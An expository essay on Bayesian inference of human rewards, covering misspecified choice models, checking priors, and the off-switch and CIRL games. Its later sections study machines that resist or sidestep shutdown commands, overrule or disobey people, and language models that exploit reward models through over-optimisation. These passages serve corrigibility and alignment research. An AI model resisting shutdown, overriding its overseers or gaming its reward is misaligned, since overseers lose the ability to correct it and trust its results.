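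The theorem also evaluates both rewards at a single discount factor. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.9, but a program infers their reward using 0.89 and then plans with 0.89 in the same environment. If the person plans as if all their later choices will be optimal, the two errors cancel, because the person's most frequent action in each state is optimal both for their true reward at 0.9 and for the inferred reward at 0.89. The errors may no longer cancel if someone corrects the discount factor without repeating the inference, or uses the inferred reward in a new environment.

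Theorem 5 is the corresponding result for transition probabilities, and it requires a discrepancy in only one action. In the earlier example, the commuter's bus is on time 80% of the time, and the commuter values the ride at 3 on average. If the analyst believes the bus is on time 79% of the time, the average changes by a hundredth of the difference in value between being on time and being late. Turning 3 into −3 would take a difference of 600, which is implausibly large for most bus rides.

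Differences of that size are realistic when an outcome is rare and terrible. Suppose a patient who always takes the option they expect to be best declines an operation that would bring relief, because they believe it kills 1 patient in 500. They must consider death at least 500 times as bad as the relief is good. If the true rate is 1 in 5,000, an analyst who uses it would conclude that the patient considers death at least 5,000 times as bad. The two probabilities differ by less than 0.002, but the inferred bound is ten times too high.

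Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a reward inferred with the Boltzmann model still ranks all policies correctly if only λ is wrong, and that no other misspecification has this guarantee for every reward. A weaker guarantee, that the inferred reward identifies the best policy, holds if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Assuming that the person is a perfect maximiser gives no such protection against any misspecification.

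The posterior can rank options correctly and still have the wrong error bars. If a person's true gap is 2 with λ = 1 and the analyst assumes λ = 0.5, the posterior after 1,000 choices is 1.00 ± 0.05. Its mean has the right sign but is 20 posterior standard deviations below the true value.

### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They agree that a carefully constructed small bias can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward, but they give conditions under which that error is at most proportional to the error in the human model. They also tested the theory on control tasks with simulated and human data.

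For one choice between two options, a small error in the probability p changes the inferred gap by about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. This constant of proportionality is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 1,000 at p = 0.999. The habit in our example raises the probability of A by 0.25 and the inferred gap by 1.02, about 4 times as much, so the error is proportional there too. It reverses the sign of the gap because the error in probability is large and the true gap is small. If a commuter takes the bus 999 times in 1,000, one additional slip per 1,000 mornings lowers the inferred gap from 6.9 to 6.2.

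Skalse and Abate criticise the conditions for the bound. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best, but potential shaping rules this out unless the analyst adds a normalisation. Many of their results also need strong log-concavity, which roughly means that the log likelihood curves by at least a fixed amount in every direction, and they leave open whether this holds in typical cases. They measure error by the squared distance between rewards, which can be small even when two rewards rank policies in opposite orders. These are fair objections to using the bound as a general guarantee. But the bound is informative for identified differences between options that the person chooses reasonably often, and analysts often want to know these differences.

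The kind of error matters as well as its size. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) consider a robot that is wrong about which options a person had. In their example, a shopper buys a product in flashy packaging because they could not properly assess the cheaper one, and a robot that overlooks this wrongly infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot mistakes the best available choice for the worst possible one and updates towards the opposite of the true reward. Other mistakes about the options do much less harm, so Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers might deliberately err in the safer direction.

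### Experiments with biased planners

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how different biases affect the posterior. They simulated eight departures from perfect planning by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. For example, an optimistic planner exaggerates the probability of good outcomes, and a myopic one looks only a few steps ahead.

The main measure was log loss, the average negative log of the posterior probability of the true reward. The experiments used 20 random environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards, so a uniform guess has a log loss of 4.16. When the analyst knew the bias exactly, seven of the eight biases had at least one setting that made behaviour more informative than perfect planning did. With 30 recorded steps, moderately strong optimism was the most informative.

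This can happen in a simulated driving task, where a driver merges into a lane with other cars and the analyst must infer which of four weights the driver puts on keeping to a target speed. The table gives results for drivers who plan three, five or seven steps ahead, and the analyst again knows how many. The last column scores a separate method that returns a single reward, and a score of 1 means that the reward points in exactly the right direction.

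| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Typical probability of the true reward | Similarity of the estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% | 0.350 |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever their reward, so the analyst learned almost nothing beyond the initial 25%. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake, which revealed their preference. The figures in the last column somewhat overstate how well that method performs, because Chan and colleagues started its search at the true reward.

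When they repeated the inference with an analyst who wrongly assumed the Boltzmann model, the loss was so much higher that the analyst could have done better by ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. In the habit example, a prior that gives the gap an equal chance of being positive or negative has a log loss of 0.69 for the sign. After 10,000 choices, the Boltzmann posterior's log loss for the sign is more than 300.

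A rough model of the bias recovered much of the loss. In many cases, an analyst who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did better than one who assumed the Boltzmann model. Modelling a short planning horizon as a low discount factor, or the reverse, also helped. These results come from simulated people who each had one bias and followed the analyst's formula except for its parameter values. Real people have several biases at once, some of which nobody has described yet.

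### Learning the biases and measuring beliefs

An analyst could try to learn a person's bias instead of assuming it. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner. One method starts from a nearly rational planner and adjusts it until it fits the person's behaviour, which relies on the normative assumption that people are close to rational. Another trains the planner on tasks where the reward is already known, which relies on the normative assumption that people plan in the same way across tasks. The benefit over the Boltzmann model was very limited, and Shah and colleagues attributed this to the network being more brittle than exact planning.

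Economists face the same difficulty with beliefs. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both the econometric and machine-learning work in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and ask whether behaviour can reveal a person's rewards, discount factor and beliefs about transitions all at once. By their count, an environment with ten states and two actions has 211 unknowns, while the policy supplies only 10 numbers. Most studies eliminate the unknown beliefs by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Methods that never estimate the transition probabilities still make this assumption implicitly, because they use the transitions that occurred in place of the ones people expected.

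If the reward is known, the analyst can infer beliefs from behaviour instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Axel Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could estimate how players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. They concluded that distorted beliefs explained the players' suboptimal choices. An analyst who had assumed correct beliefs and tried to infer the reward might have concluded that the players enjoyed serving in certain directions.

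Tennis is unusual because almost everyone agrees on what the players want. The analyst could ask the patient who declined the operation what risk they expected. An answer of 1 in 500 would remove the tenfold error, if the patient acted on that figure.

Predicting how people respond to a change is a stronger test of a choice model than predicting more of the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite work by Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin, who estimated a model on the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how behaviour changed in the treatment group. The Boltzmann model in the habit example would fail such a test. Fitted to the unpaid choices alone, it predicts that the person will take A 82.0% of the time when offered a payment worth 1, but the actual figure is 77.3%. The failure would not show whether the error came from the missing habit or the assumed worth of the payment.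 Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who do not optimise, or on telling whether poor choices come from limited planning or from false beliefs.

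## Whether a prior over human preferences can be checked

We can test a model of choice against a person's behaviour, and the Boltzmann model failed such a test when someone paid the person to take A. The prior on the reward function is harder to test because part of it concerns things that never show in behaviour. We can still work out what the prior implies about a person and judge whether those implications are believable.

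### What a Gaussian prior implies about a person

The usual prior has mean zero, a standard deviation of 1 for each reward, and a kernel that makes the rewards of similar situations similar. Its most probable reward function is zero everywhere, which describes someone who doesn't care what happens. Where evidence is lacking, the estimate moves back towards zero.

The prior is also symmetric, since every reward function has the same density as its negative. Before seeing any behaviour, an analyst with this prior thinks a stranger is as likely to prefer breaking a leg as to prefer keeping it whole. Watching the stranger take care on the stairs would soon correct that belief, but it would not correct the same belief about outcomes that people rarely face.

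A Gaussian prior makes extreme rewards almost impossible. If a standard deviation of 1 suits everyday matters such as the bus and the bicycle, a reward below −10 has a prior probability of about 1 in 10²³. Yet most parents would consider the death of a child far more than ten times as bad as a missed bus. A standard deviation of 1,000 would allow for this, but it would leave only a 0.06% probability that the values of the bus and the bicycle are within 1 of each other. A distribution with heavier tails would fit both cases better, but the simple Gaussian formulas would no longer apply.

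The choice of kernel can make the prior a poor fit for strict rules. Suppose a vegetarian assigns a value of 0 to a dish without meat and −2 to any dish with meat, even 5 grams. The analyst uses the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), where x is the amount of meat and ℓ is 50 grams. Under this prior, the values of dishes with 0 and 5 grams typically differ by 0.1, so a drop of 2 is 20 standard deviations. If the analyst learns the exact values at 0 and 50 grams, the posterior for the 5-gram dish is −0.20 ± 0.06, and the true value is 30 standard deviations below this. The rougher kernel exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ) gives −0.17 ± 0.42, which still leaves the true value more than four standard deviations away.

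Offering the 5-gram dish would expose the mistake, but an analyst who trusts the error bar of 0.06 has little reason to offer it. Adding a feature for "contains any meat" would fix the problem, but the analyst must already suspect a rule about meat to add it, and the next person's rule may be about alcohol or working on Sundays.

### Drilling for the answer

Geophysicists can sometimes base their priors on direct measurements. Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, describes inferring the conductivity of an underground layer from indirect measurements, where an analyst can derive a Gaussian prior from direct readings at a few boreholes. Scales, in *Probabilistic Characterization of Geologic Info*, estimates a prior over layered earth models from a well log. Geophysicists can check such priors by drilling another hole, but there is no equivalent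 check for a prior over human preferences because nobody can measure a reward directly.

Even so, some geophysicists and statisticians object to using priors in these problems when the analyst knows only a bound, which is common. For example, electric currents in the Earth's core probably produce less heat than flows out through the surface. In suitable coordinates this becomes ‖x‖² ≤ 1, where x has infinitely many components. A Bayesian has to replace the bound with a probability distribution, and a distribution that adds no information beyond the bound would have to treat all directions alike.

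Backus (1987), in *Isotropic Probability Measures in Infinite Dimensional Spaces*, proved that an isotropic distribution in infinitely many dimensions cannot express a bound on ‖x‖. Apart from any probability placed exactly on x = 0, every such distribution is a mixture of Gaussians, each with the same variance in all directions. The sum of the first n squared components therefore grows roughly in proportion to n, so ‖x‖² is infinite with probability 1, which violates the bound. Backus had suggested in 1970 that analysts might replace bounds with distributions, but later called the suggestion wrong.

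With finitely many components the conflict is milder. Backus (1995), in *Hydromagnetic Conditions near the Core-Mantle Boundary*, notes that replacing an upper bound with a Gaussian adds a lower bound that was not part of the original constraint. In three dimensions, this lower bound is a twentieth of the upper bound at the 90% level. For 1,000 independent rewards, the same calculation puts it at 86% of the upper bound, so the analyst starts out almost certain of the overall size of a person's rewards. *Comparing hard and soft prior bounds in geophysical inverse problems* (Backus, 1988) concludes that results based on softened bounds are suspect because the distributions contain so much unsupported information.

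The statistician Philip Stark extended the criticism to supposedly uninformative priors in *Constraints versus Priors* (2015). *Bayesian and Frequentist Estimation and Inference*, a set of notes adapted partly from that paper, gives the example of a vector known only to have length at most 1. If the vector has 1,000 components, a uniform prior over the allowed region implies a 99.996% probability that the length exceeds 0.99. A prior that makes every length equally probable instead puts 99% of the probability in a region with 0.004% of the volume.

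### The Bayesian answer

Jackson and Sambridge (2005), in *Softening a hard quadratic bound to a prior pdf*, accept the second option for the magnetic field at the boundary of the Earth's core. They argue that prior information justifies working in finitely many dimensions, which avoids Backus's theorem. They also make every length equally probable. Curtis and Lomax (2001) point out that seismologists often have a separate bound on each parameter, and that the worst difficulties come from quadratic bounds, which tie the parameters together.

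A more basic answer is that Backus's theorem applies only to priors that treat all directions alike, which hardly anyone uses. The smooth priors that Knapik and colleagues studied give less variance to rapid oscillations, so their draws have a finite size. Such priors do add information to the bound, but Bayesians add it deliberately, because geophysicists' knowledge of the Earth goes beyond that one inequality.

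Some of this extra information can be tested. Backus describes work by Catherine Constable and Robert Parker, who modelled the components of the magnetic field of Earth's core as independent Gaussians whose variance depends only on how fine the component is. The model fitted satellite data well, but they left out the dipole, the largest component, because it was already known to be anomalously large. They also left out the finest components because magnetism in the crust hides them, so using the model as a prior for those components is extrapolation.

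An analyst of preferences could likewise test the Gaussian on the rewards that behaviour identifies and extrapolate to the rest. That would be better than no test, but a person's strictest prohibition could be an exception of the same kind as the dipole.

A pragmatic Bayesian may not regard the prior as a belief. *What is a prior distribution?* (2012) gives the example of estimating your own weight with a Gaussian prior whose standard deviation is 10,000. Nobody believes this prior, but it works because a reading from a bathroom scale has far more influence on the estimate. For the person who prefers A to B by 2, there is no such measurement to compare A with C. The probability that A beats C therefore depends on the prior, and is 0.92 with prior variances of 1 but 0.50 with standard deviations of 10,000.

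### Comparing the prior with behaviour

The most direct test is a prior predictive check, in which the analyst draws rewards from the prior, simulates the behaviour they would produce, and compares it with what people do. Under the prior with standard deviation 1 and a Boltzmann model with λ = 1, only about 0.1% of commuters would choose the same option out of two more than 99% of the time. If a fifth of real commuters do so, the prior or the choice model is wrong.

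Evans, in *Review (MR3407720) for Mathematical Reviews*, recommends checking the model first and then the prior, and considers the prior suspect if the truth appears to lie in its tails. The narrow prior for the three meters would have failed such a check, because the first reading was seven standard deviations from the prior's mean. Evans adds that conclusions tend to be most sensitive to the prior when it conflicts with the data.

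Neither check can test the prior over the unidentified part of the reward. The difference between A and B has a variance of 5 whether their prior variances are 1 and 4 or 4 and 1, so both priors predict the same choices between A and B. Observing those choices cannot favour either prior, although they give different predictions for A and C.

A hierarchical prior uses data from many people to estimate how preferences vary in a population. Florens and Simoni show that data can determine the settings of such a prior in some models, including some where a Gaussian process describes how people differ. This is possible when the settings are a known function of something the data identify. A large survey of choices between A and B would reveal the total variance of 5, but not how much of it comes from each option.

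The survey would be more useful if other people had also chosen between A and C. Their choices would be evidence about a person who has never been offered C, provided that this person resembles them. The survey still could not detect potential shaping, because shaping changes nobody's behaviour in the environment they share.

Even when behaviour identifies a quantity, checking how it is distributed across a population takes a lot of data. Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, considers a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 4 mmHg for the average effects of blood pressure drugs. Confirming it empirically would require the true effects of dozens of drugs, perhaps thousands. For preferences, the rare cases matter most. If 1 person in 100 holds some strict rule, a sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of including nobody who does. The analyst also never sees anyone's true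 rewards, only estimates that depend on a choice model.

### Planted rewards and direct questions

In simulation-based calibration, the analyst draws rewards from the prior, simulates behaviour from them, and counts how often the posterior intervals contain those rewards, as in the coverage test of QVIRL. This checks only whether the posterior is computed correctly. A prior with a standard deviation of 1 passes as easily as one with a standard deviation of 10, because the test rewards are drawn from whichever prior is being used.

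The analyst can also simulate people whose rewards do not come from the prior, to measure the effect of a wrong prior. If the values of A and B are twice as spread out as the prior assumes, the 95% interval for A's value contains the truth for only 67% of simulated people, even with unlimited data on choices between the two. The simulation cannot show whether real people resemble the simulated ones, which was the original question.

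Asking people directly can reveal parts of the reward that their choices do not. A vegetarian can state in one sentence a rule that the smooth kernel would get badly wrong, and the person who was never offered C can say whether they would prefer it to A. People can also say what they would want after thinking it over, which may differ from what they usually choose.

But answers are new data and need their own forward map. Some people exaggerate, some want to please the interviewer, and some have never thought about C. Suppose our analyst starts from 1.00 ± 0.71 for the value of A relative to C, and the person says that A is better by 3. If the person's answers may all be off by the same unknown amount, with a standard deviation of 0.71, the posterior becomes 2.00 ± 0.50. Repeating the question would not reduce the 0.50. The analyst has replaced part of the assumption about the person's values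 with an assumption about the person's honesty and self-knowledge. This is often an improvement, because we can sometimes compare what people say with what they later do.

### How much a slightly wrong prior matters

None of these checks can confirm a prior exactly, and even small errors in a prior or model can greatly change the posterior estimate. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) considers all the models and priors close to the analyst's own in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It proves that if the data are continuous and recorded precisely enough, the posterior estimates from these neighbours span the whole range of values that the quantity being estimated can take, for any amount of data.

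Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, explain how this happens. In their example, four readings between 0 and 1 (0.15, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.40) come from a bell-like distribution with unknown mean θ, and the posterior mean of θ is 0.26. They then cut a tiny notch at each of the four readings in the distribution for every θ below 0.99, so that its density there is zero. Narrowing the notches brings the new model as close to the old one as we like. But only values of θ above 0.99 are now compatible with the data, so the posterior mean rises above 0.99. Under θ = 0.99, four readings as low as these have a probability of about 10⁻³⁸.

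Wallstrom and Higdon object that nobody could place the notches before seeing the data or would believe in them afterwards. Owhadi and colleagues reply that robust Bayesian analysis always looks for the worst prior after seeing the data, so this objection would rule out the whole approach. That reply seems too strong, because the worst prior in Giacomini and Kitagawa's method is the same whatever the data turn out to be. The prior that gives the highest posterior mean for A's value puts that value at the top of the identified set for every possible gap.

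Owhadi and colleagues have a better reply, which is that learning from data makes sensitivity unavoidable. They require the probability of the data under each model to be within a factor of α of a reference value. In one example, the largest possible posterior probability of an event is 0.5 when α is 1, but then the analyst can learn nothing from the data. It rises to 0.8 when α is 2 and 0.99 when α is 10.

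How sensitive the posterior is to small changes in the model depends on how we measure those changes. Sprungk measures them by their effect on the log likelihood, so a notch that reduces a density to zero counts as an infinitely large change. With this measure, small changes to the model have small effects on the posterior, although the posterior becomes more sensitive as it narrows. However, *Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors* (2026) still describes an obstacle, because robustness requires stability under total variation, while the standard proofs that posteriors converge to the truth use the stronger Kullback–Leibler divergence.

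The theorem does not apply directly to choices from a short menu, because the model cannot be altered only in a narrow range around an observation such as "took the bus". Owhadi and colleagues themselves find Bayesian methods robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite. That robustness covers only quantities that the distribution of the data determines, so it does not extend to the comparison between A and C.

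Suppose an analyst with prior variances of 1 moves 1% of the prior probability to the single hypothesis that A is worth −3 and B is worth −5. If the best-fitting gap is exactly 2, this hypothesis has 28% of the posterior probability after 1,000 choices and 80% after 100,000, when the probability that A beats C has fallen from 0.92 to below 0.2. As with the notches, this works only because the hypothesis matches the data so precisely. If the analyst had spread the same 1% over all gaps in proportion to the original prior, its share of the posterior would have stayed at 1%, and the probability that A beats C would have fallen only to 0.91. Such tuned priors are therefore a smaller worry than the choice between ordinary ones, which moved the same probability from 0.67 to 0.96.

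### Who needs the prior to be checked

For a subjective Bayesian, a prior is right if it accurately describes what the analyst believes. *Bayesian and Frequentist Estimation and Inference* illustrates this with a prior for the load on a structure. To show that the prior is wrong, we would have to test the analyst, for instance by offering bets, rather than measure the structure. The usual defence of this view is that people whose probabilities are incoherent can be led to accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

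The position is consistent, and no theorem about coverage refutes it. But it gives little support to the zero-mean Gaussian prior on rewards, because hardly any analyst would accept an even bet that a stranger would rather break a leg than not. According to the notes, analysts choose priors mainly for convenience, convention or some formal property, and the notes' author has never seen a serious attempt to base one on an analyst's own beliefs. The author also asks why anyone else should care about the result. That question is especially awkward here, because the person whose values are being inferred may disagree with the analyst about them.

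A frequentist wants correct coverage for this person, whatever their true values are. Wasserman (2013) argues in *Wasserman on Wasserman* that in high-dimensional problems we have to choose between such guarantees and subjective beliefs. We can work from bounds alone, but then we can answer fewer questions. Backus (1988) found in *Confidence Set Inference* that a bound on heat flow is enough to estimate averages of the core's magnetic field over discs, but not the field at a single point.

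Frequentist methods can measure how much a prior contributes. In the earlier example with limits of −3 and 3, unlimited data put the value of A between −1 and 3. An analyst who guesses 1 has a squared error of at most 4, and no other rule can guarantee less. Under the Gaussian prior with variances of 1, the expected squared error is 0.5. The notes attribute this kind of difference to information that the prior added. Frequentists still need a source for the limits of −3 and 3, and according to the notes, both frequentists and Bayesians tend to invent constraints stricter than the science supports.

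### Whether there is a reward function to find

Both camps assume that the person has a reward function the analyst doesn't know. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that AI alignment research should stop treating preferences as basic, whether as a description of people, as something to infer from behaviour, or as a standard for what a machine should do.

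*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people have preferences at several levels and over several time horizons, that it is unclear which of them should count, and that people also form preferences during the interaction that is supposed to reveal them. A vegetarian who has never thought about meat grown from cells may have no view until someone asks, and may answer differently after a conversation about farming. There is then no fixed value for a 95% interval to contain, so neither more data nor a better prior would give the interval the right coverage.

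One reply is that a reward function can be useful without being a fact about anyone's mind. Rawat and Rust describe a 360-million-parameter model fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. It inferred how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. This did not require each traveller to have a fixed and complete set of values. The reply works for predictions and recommendations, which we can test against later trips, but it does not give a meaning to error bars on how much a traveller really values scenery.

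## What changes when a machine acts on the posterior

In 2019 Stuart Russell proposed three principles for beneficial machines. A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, it should start uncertain about what they are, and it should treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. As Bajgar and colleagues point out, Bayesian reward inference is one way to put these principles into practice, because the prior represents the initial uncertainty and demonstrations reduce it.

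The uncertainty affects what the machine should do only if the machine can still learn about the reward. If it can't, it should plan for the posterior mean reward, however wide the posterior is, as we saw earlier. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) observe in *The Off-Switch Game* that an off switch gives the machine a way to learn, because a person's decision to press it is evidence about what they want.

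### The off-switch game

A machine is considering an action that has value U to a person, but it doesn't know U. Doing nothing is worth 0. The machine can switch itself off, act at once and bypass the off switch, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the machine off.

Acting at once is worth E[U] on average. If the person knows U and never makes a mistake, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], because they block the action exactly when it would harm them. The value of deferring is therefore

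Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The expected gain from asking first is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine gives some probability to U being positive and some to it being negative. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example of Russell's. An assistant thinks a hotel booking is worth between −40 and 60 to its owner, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18, because the owner has a 60% chance of approving, and an approved booking is worth 30 on average.

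We can do the same calculation for the person who chose A over B 88% of the time. A machine must now choose A or C for them, and C is worth 0, so U is u(A). For a Gaussian posterior with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ)

where φ and Φ are the standard Gaussian density and cumulative distribution function. The table uses the same three priors as before.

| Prior variances of A and B | u(A) after the data | Value of deferring before the data | Value of deferring after the data |
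|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 0.40 ± 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 1 and 1 | 1.00 ± 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.025 |
| 4 and 1 | 1.60 ± 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.013 |

Suppose that answering a question takes time and attention worth 0.05 to the person. The machine with the first prior asks, and the other two choose A without asking, although all three saw the same behaviour. If A is worth −1 to this person and B is worth −3, the person loses 1 every time one of those two machines chooses A. In the last row, the record reduced the value of asking about C by 98%, even though it never included C as an option.

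### When the person makes mistakes

A car driving a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark. To allow for mistakes, they let the person follow the Boltzmann model, with a probability π(U) of allowing the action, and prove that for a Gaussian belief

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction)

A correction is a person's decision that overrides what the machine would have done alone. The first term measures how strongly that decision depends on U. The second term is what the machine would expect to lose if something unrelated to U pressed the switch as often as the person does.

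For positive μ, Δ equals −E[U/(1 + exp(U/λ))], where λ is the randomness of the person's answers. The Gaussian density divided by 1 + exp(U/λ) equals a function symmetric about zero multiplied by exp(U(μ/σ² − 1/(2λ))). So Δ is positive, and deferring is worthwhile, only if λ is less than σ²/(2μ). For the choice between A and C, this limit equals a quarter of the prior variance of B, even though B isn't one of the options in that choice.

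Deferring means carrying out whatever the person says. Neth distinguishes this from listening to the answer and then deciding. For a machine that maximises expected value, listening first never lowers the expected value, but the machine can still overrule the person. The same symmetry argument gives the number of independent refusals of A needed to bring the posterior mean of u(A) below zero.

| Prior variances of A and B | Largest λ at which the machine defers | Value of deferring if λ = 1 | Refusals in a row before it gives up A |
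|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.25 | −0.19 | 5 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.25 | −0.21 | 5 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.025 | −0.26 | 41 |

The second and fourth priors both give an estimate of 1.00 for A, but the person has to refuse 5 times under one and 41 times under the other. If the machine allows that the person may have a lasting misunderstanding, repeated refusals are even weaker evidence.

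In Neth's own example, an assistant puts the value of the hotel between −10 and 90. It should book without asking if more than about 1.2% of its owner's answers are misleading. With the earlier range of −40 to 60, that threshold would be 31%. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify the reward function correctly. Neth argues, and the tables support this, that once answers can mislead, designers have to worry about the prior instead, which is presumably just as hard to specify.

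Designers could choose a prior because it makes the machine defer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that uncertainty is necessary for deferring to a person of bounded rationality, and leaves open how to design such priors. Choosing a prior this way would make the machine less useful. In the simulations of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the correct posterior, and extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. They assume that the designer knows how U varies among customers, for instance from market research.

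### Errors the machine cannot see

Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the machine's incentive to defer depends on its model being correct. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, one action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person and another is worth 1, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. With probability 10%, a programming error turns the minus sign into a plus. The faulty machine then prefers the first action whatever it learns about θ and whatever the person orders. In 5% of cases the error is present and θ is 1, so the person loses 50. Averaged over all cases, this is a loss of 2.5, which is more than the 2 they could gain at most.

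A shutdown command doesn't help if the faulty machine decides whether to obey. If the designers hard-code obedience, the person can earn 0.9 on average. But the loss returns if the machine can avoid the situations in which the command works. Carey notes that a wrong prior would cause the same problem, and recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that the machine has no incentive to remove.

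This could happen without a programming error, as in the habit example, where the Boltzmann model put almost all its probability on the wrong preference. If the machine has observed those 10,000 choices and counts each refusal of A as one more choice of B, it would take about 2,500 consecutive refusals before it inferred that the person prefers B.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that a machine with a correct model serves an imperfect person better by sometimes disobeying. One possible safeguard is to use the maximum likelihood estimate, without a prior. The machine then obeys a first order whenever some reward could justify it, provided the estimate's size has a generous limit. Neither the posterior mean nor the MAP estimate guarantees this. In the choice between A and C, a machine without a prior would give up A after one refusal.

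They also find that a machine whose model lacks a feature the person cares about is less obedient than it should be, while irrelevant extra features make it more obedient. This suggests a test in which the machine obeys its first few orders regardless and checks how often its maximum likelihood estimate would have led it to follow a first order. If that rate is well below 100%, a feature is probably missing and the machine should keep obeying. In simulations with ten such orders, the test helped machines with missing features and did not harm the others. Carey replies with a counterexample in which a machine records two different actions as one. It predicts every order perfectly, passes the test, and then carries out the worse action.

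A later essay, *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, answers that any method can fail if someone builds it wrongly. It relaxes other assumptions of the game and finds that strict obedience soon breaks down, though often harmlessly. In a game of 100 rounds, a machine told to shut down after proposing a bad action may instead pause and propose a better one. Letting the person say "wait" restores obedience. The essay also argues that nobody wants an assistant that asks before picking up each mug, and that it is better to ask only when uncertain, as long as the uncertainty is calibrated. This is a fair defence against everyday mistakes, but it doesn't help with the machine that needs 41 refusals, because that machine's uncertainty is not calibrated.

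Even with a correct model and a perfectly rational person, a machine can do better by not always deferring if it knows things the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give an example in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. A person knows which version of an operating system they have, and their assistant knows which version some file-deletion code was written for. If the assistant always waits for approval, the best average payoff is 1. If it runs code for the older version immediately and waits for approval only with code for the newer version, the average is 1.75. Giving the person more information can also make the assistant defer less.

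### Planning for bad cases

A machine that cannot ask the human can still be cautious. Chan and van der Schaar say that one reason to want a posterior over rewards in medicine is that it allows risk-averse imitation. They cite work that maximises the conditional value at risk, which is the average outcome over a chosen fraction of cases, taken from the worst end. For A, the average over the worst tenth of the posterior is −1.17 under the first of the three priors, −0.24 under the second and 0.03 under the third. A machine that maximises this average therefore chooses C under the first two priors and A under the third.

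This kind of planning still works when the estimate is somewhat too high, as long as the error bar is wide enough, but not when the lower tail is too thin. If the prior makes a reward below −10 practically impossible, the worst tenth won't include one, however strongly the person feels about a prohibition that was never tested in the recorded behaviour.

Unidentified directions can also remove the caution. Suppose a tram is worth 1 ± 1 more to a commuter than a bus. The worst tenth of the posterior for this difference averages −0.8, so a cautious machine that judges by it keeps the commuter on the bus. Now add an unidentified general level to both values, with a prior standard deviation of 1. The worst tenth averages −1.8 for the bus and −1.5 for the tram, so a machine that judges each value separately switches to the tram, although the difference between them has not changed. Applying the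 caution to differences from a baseline avoids this, because the common level cancels.

A machine could instead plan for the worst prior in a set. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* warns that choosing the worst prior separately after each possible observation can introduce beliefs outside the original set. In its example, every prior in the set gives a policy an average effect of zero, so the worst expected loss from always approving it is zero, but the worst expected losses calculated after each observation average 0.8 if the data are 90% reliable. This inconsistency does not arise with Giacomini and Kitagawa's set of priors, which allows every distribution over the identified set.

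### Choosing what to ask

The posterior can also guide which questions the machine asks. Suppose it must decide between A and C today and between B and C tomorrow. Under the first prior, an accurate answer about A is worth 0.19 and one about B is worth 0.013. Under the third prior, these values are reversed. A machine with the first prior would therefore ask about A first, while one with the third prior would start with B, even though both have seen the same behaviour.

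If the machines go on to ask both questions, they end up with the same knowledge, and the wrong prior has affected only the order. A wrong prior therefore does less harm in choosing questions than in the other two uses, but it can still do harm if a machine stops early. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, the machine with equal prior variances asks neither, because each answer is worth only 0.025, so it never gets an answer that could correct its prior.

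### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models face these problems on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model that scores responses. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. A simpler method, best-of-N, generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

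Both methods favour responses that the reward model scores too highly. Suppose 100 responses are equally good and each score has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 2.5 too high on average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the underlying problem as a shift in distribution, since a reward model that is accurate on the responses people compared may be unreliable on those that optimisation finds. When scores rise without any gain in quality, researchers call it over-optimisation or reward hacking.

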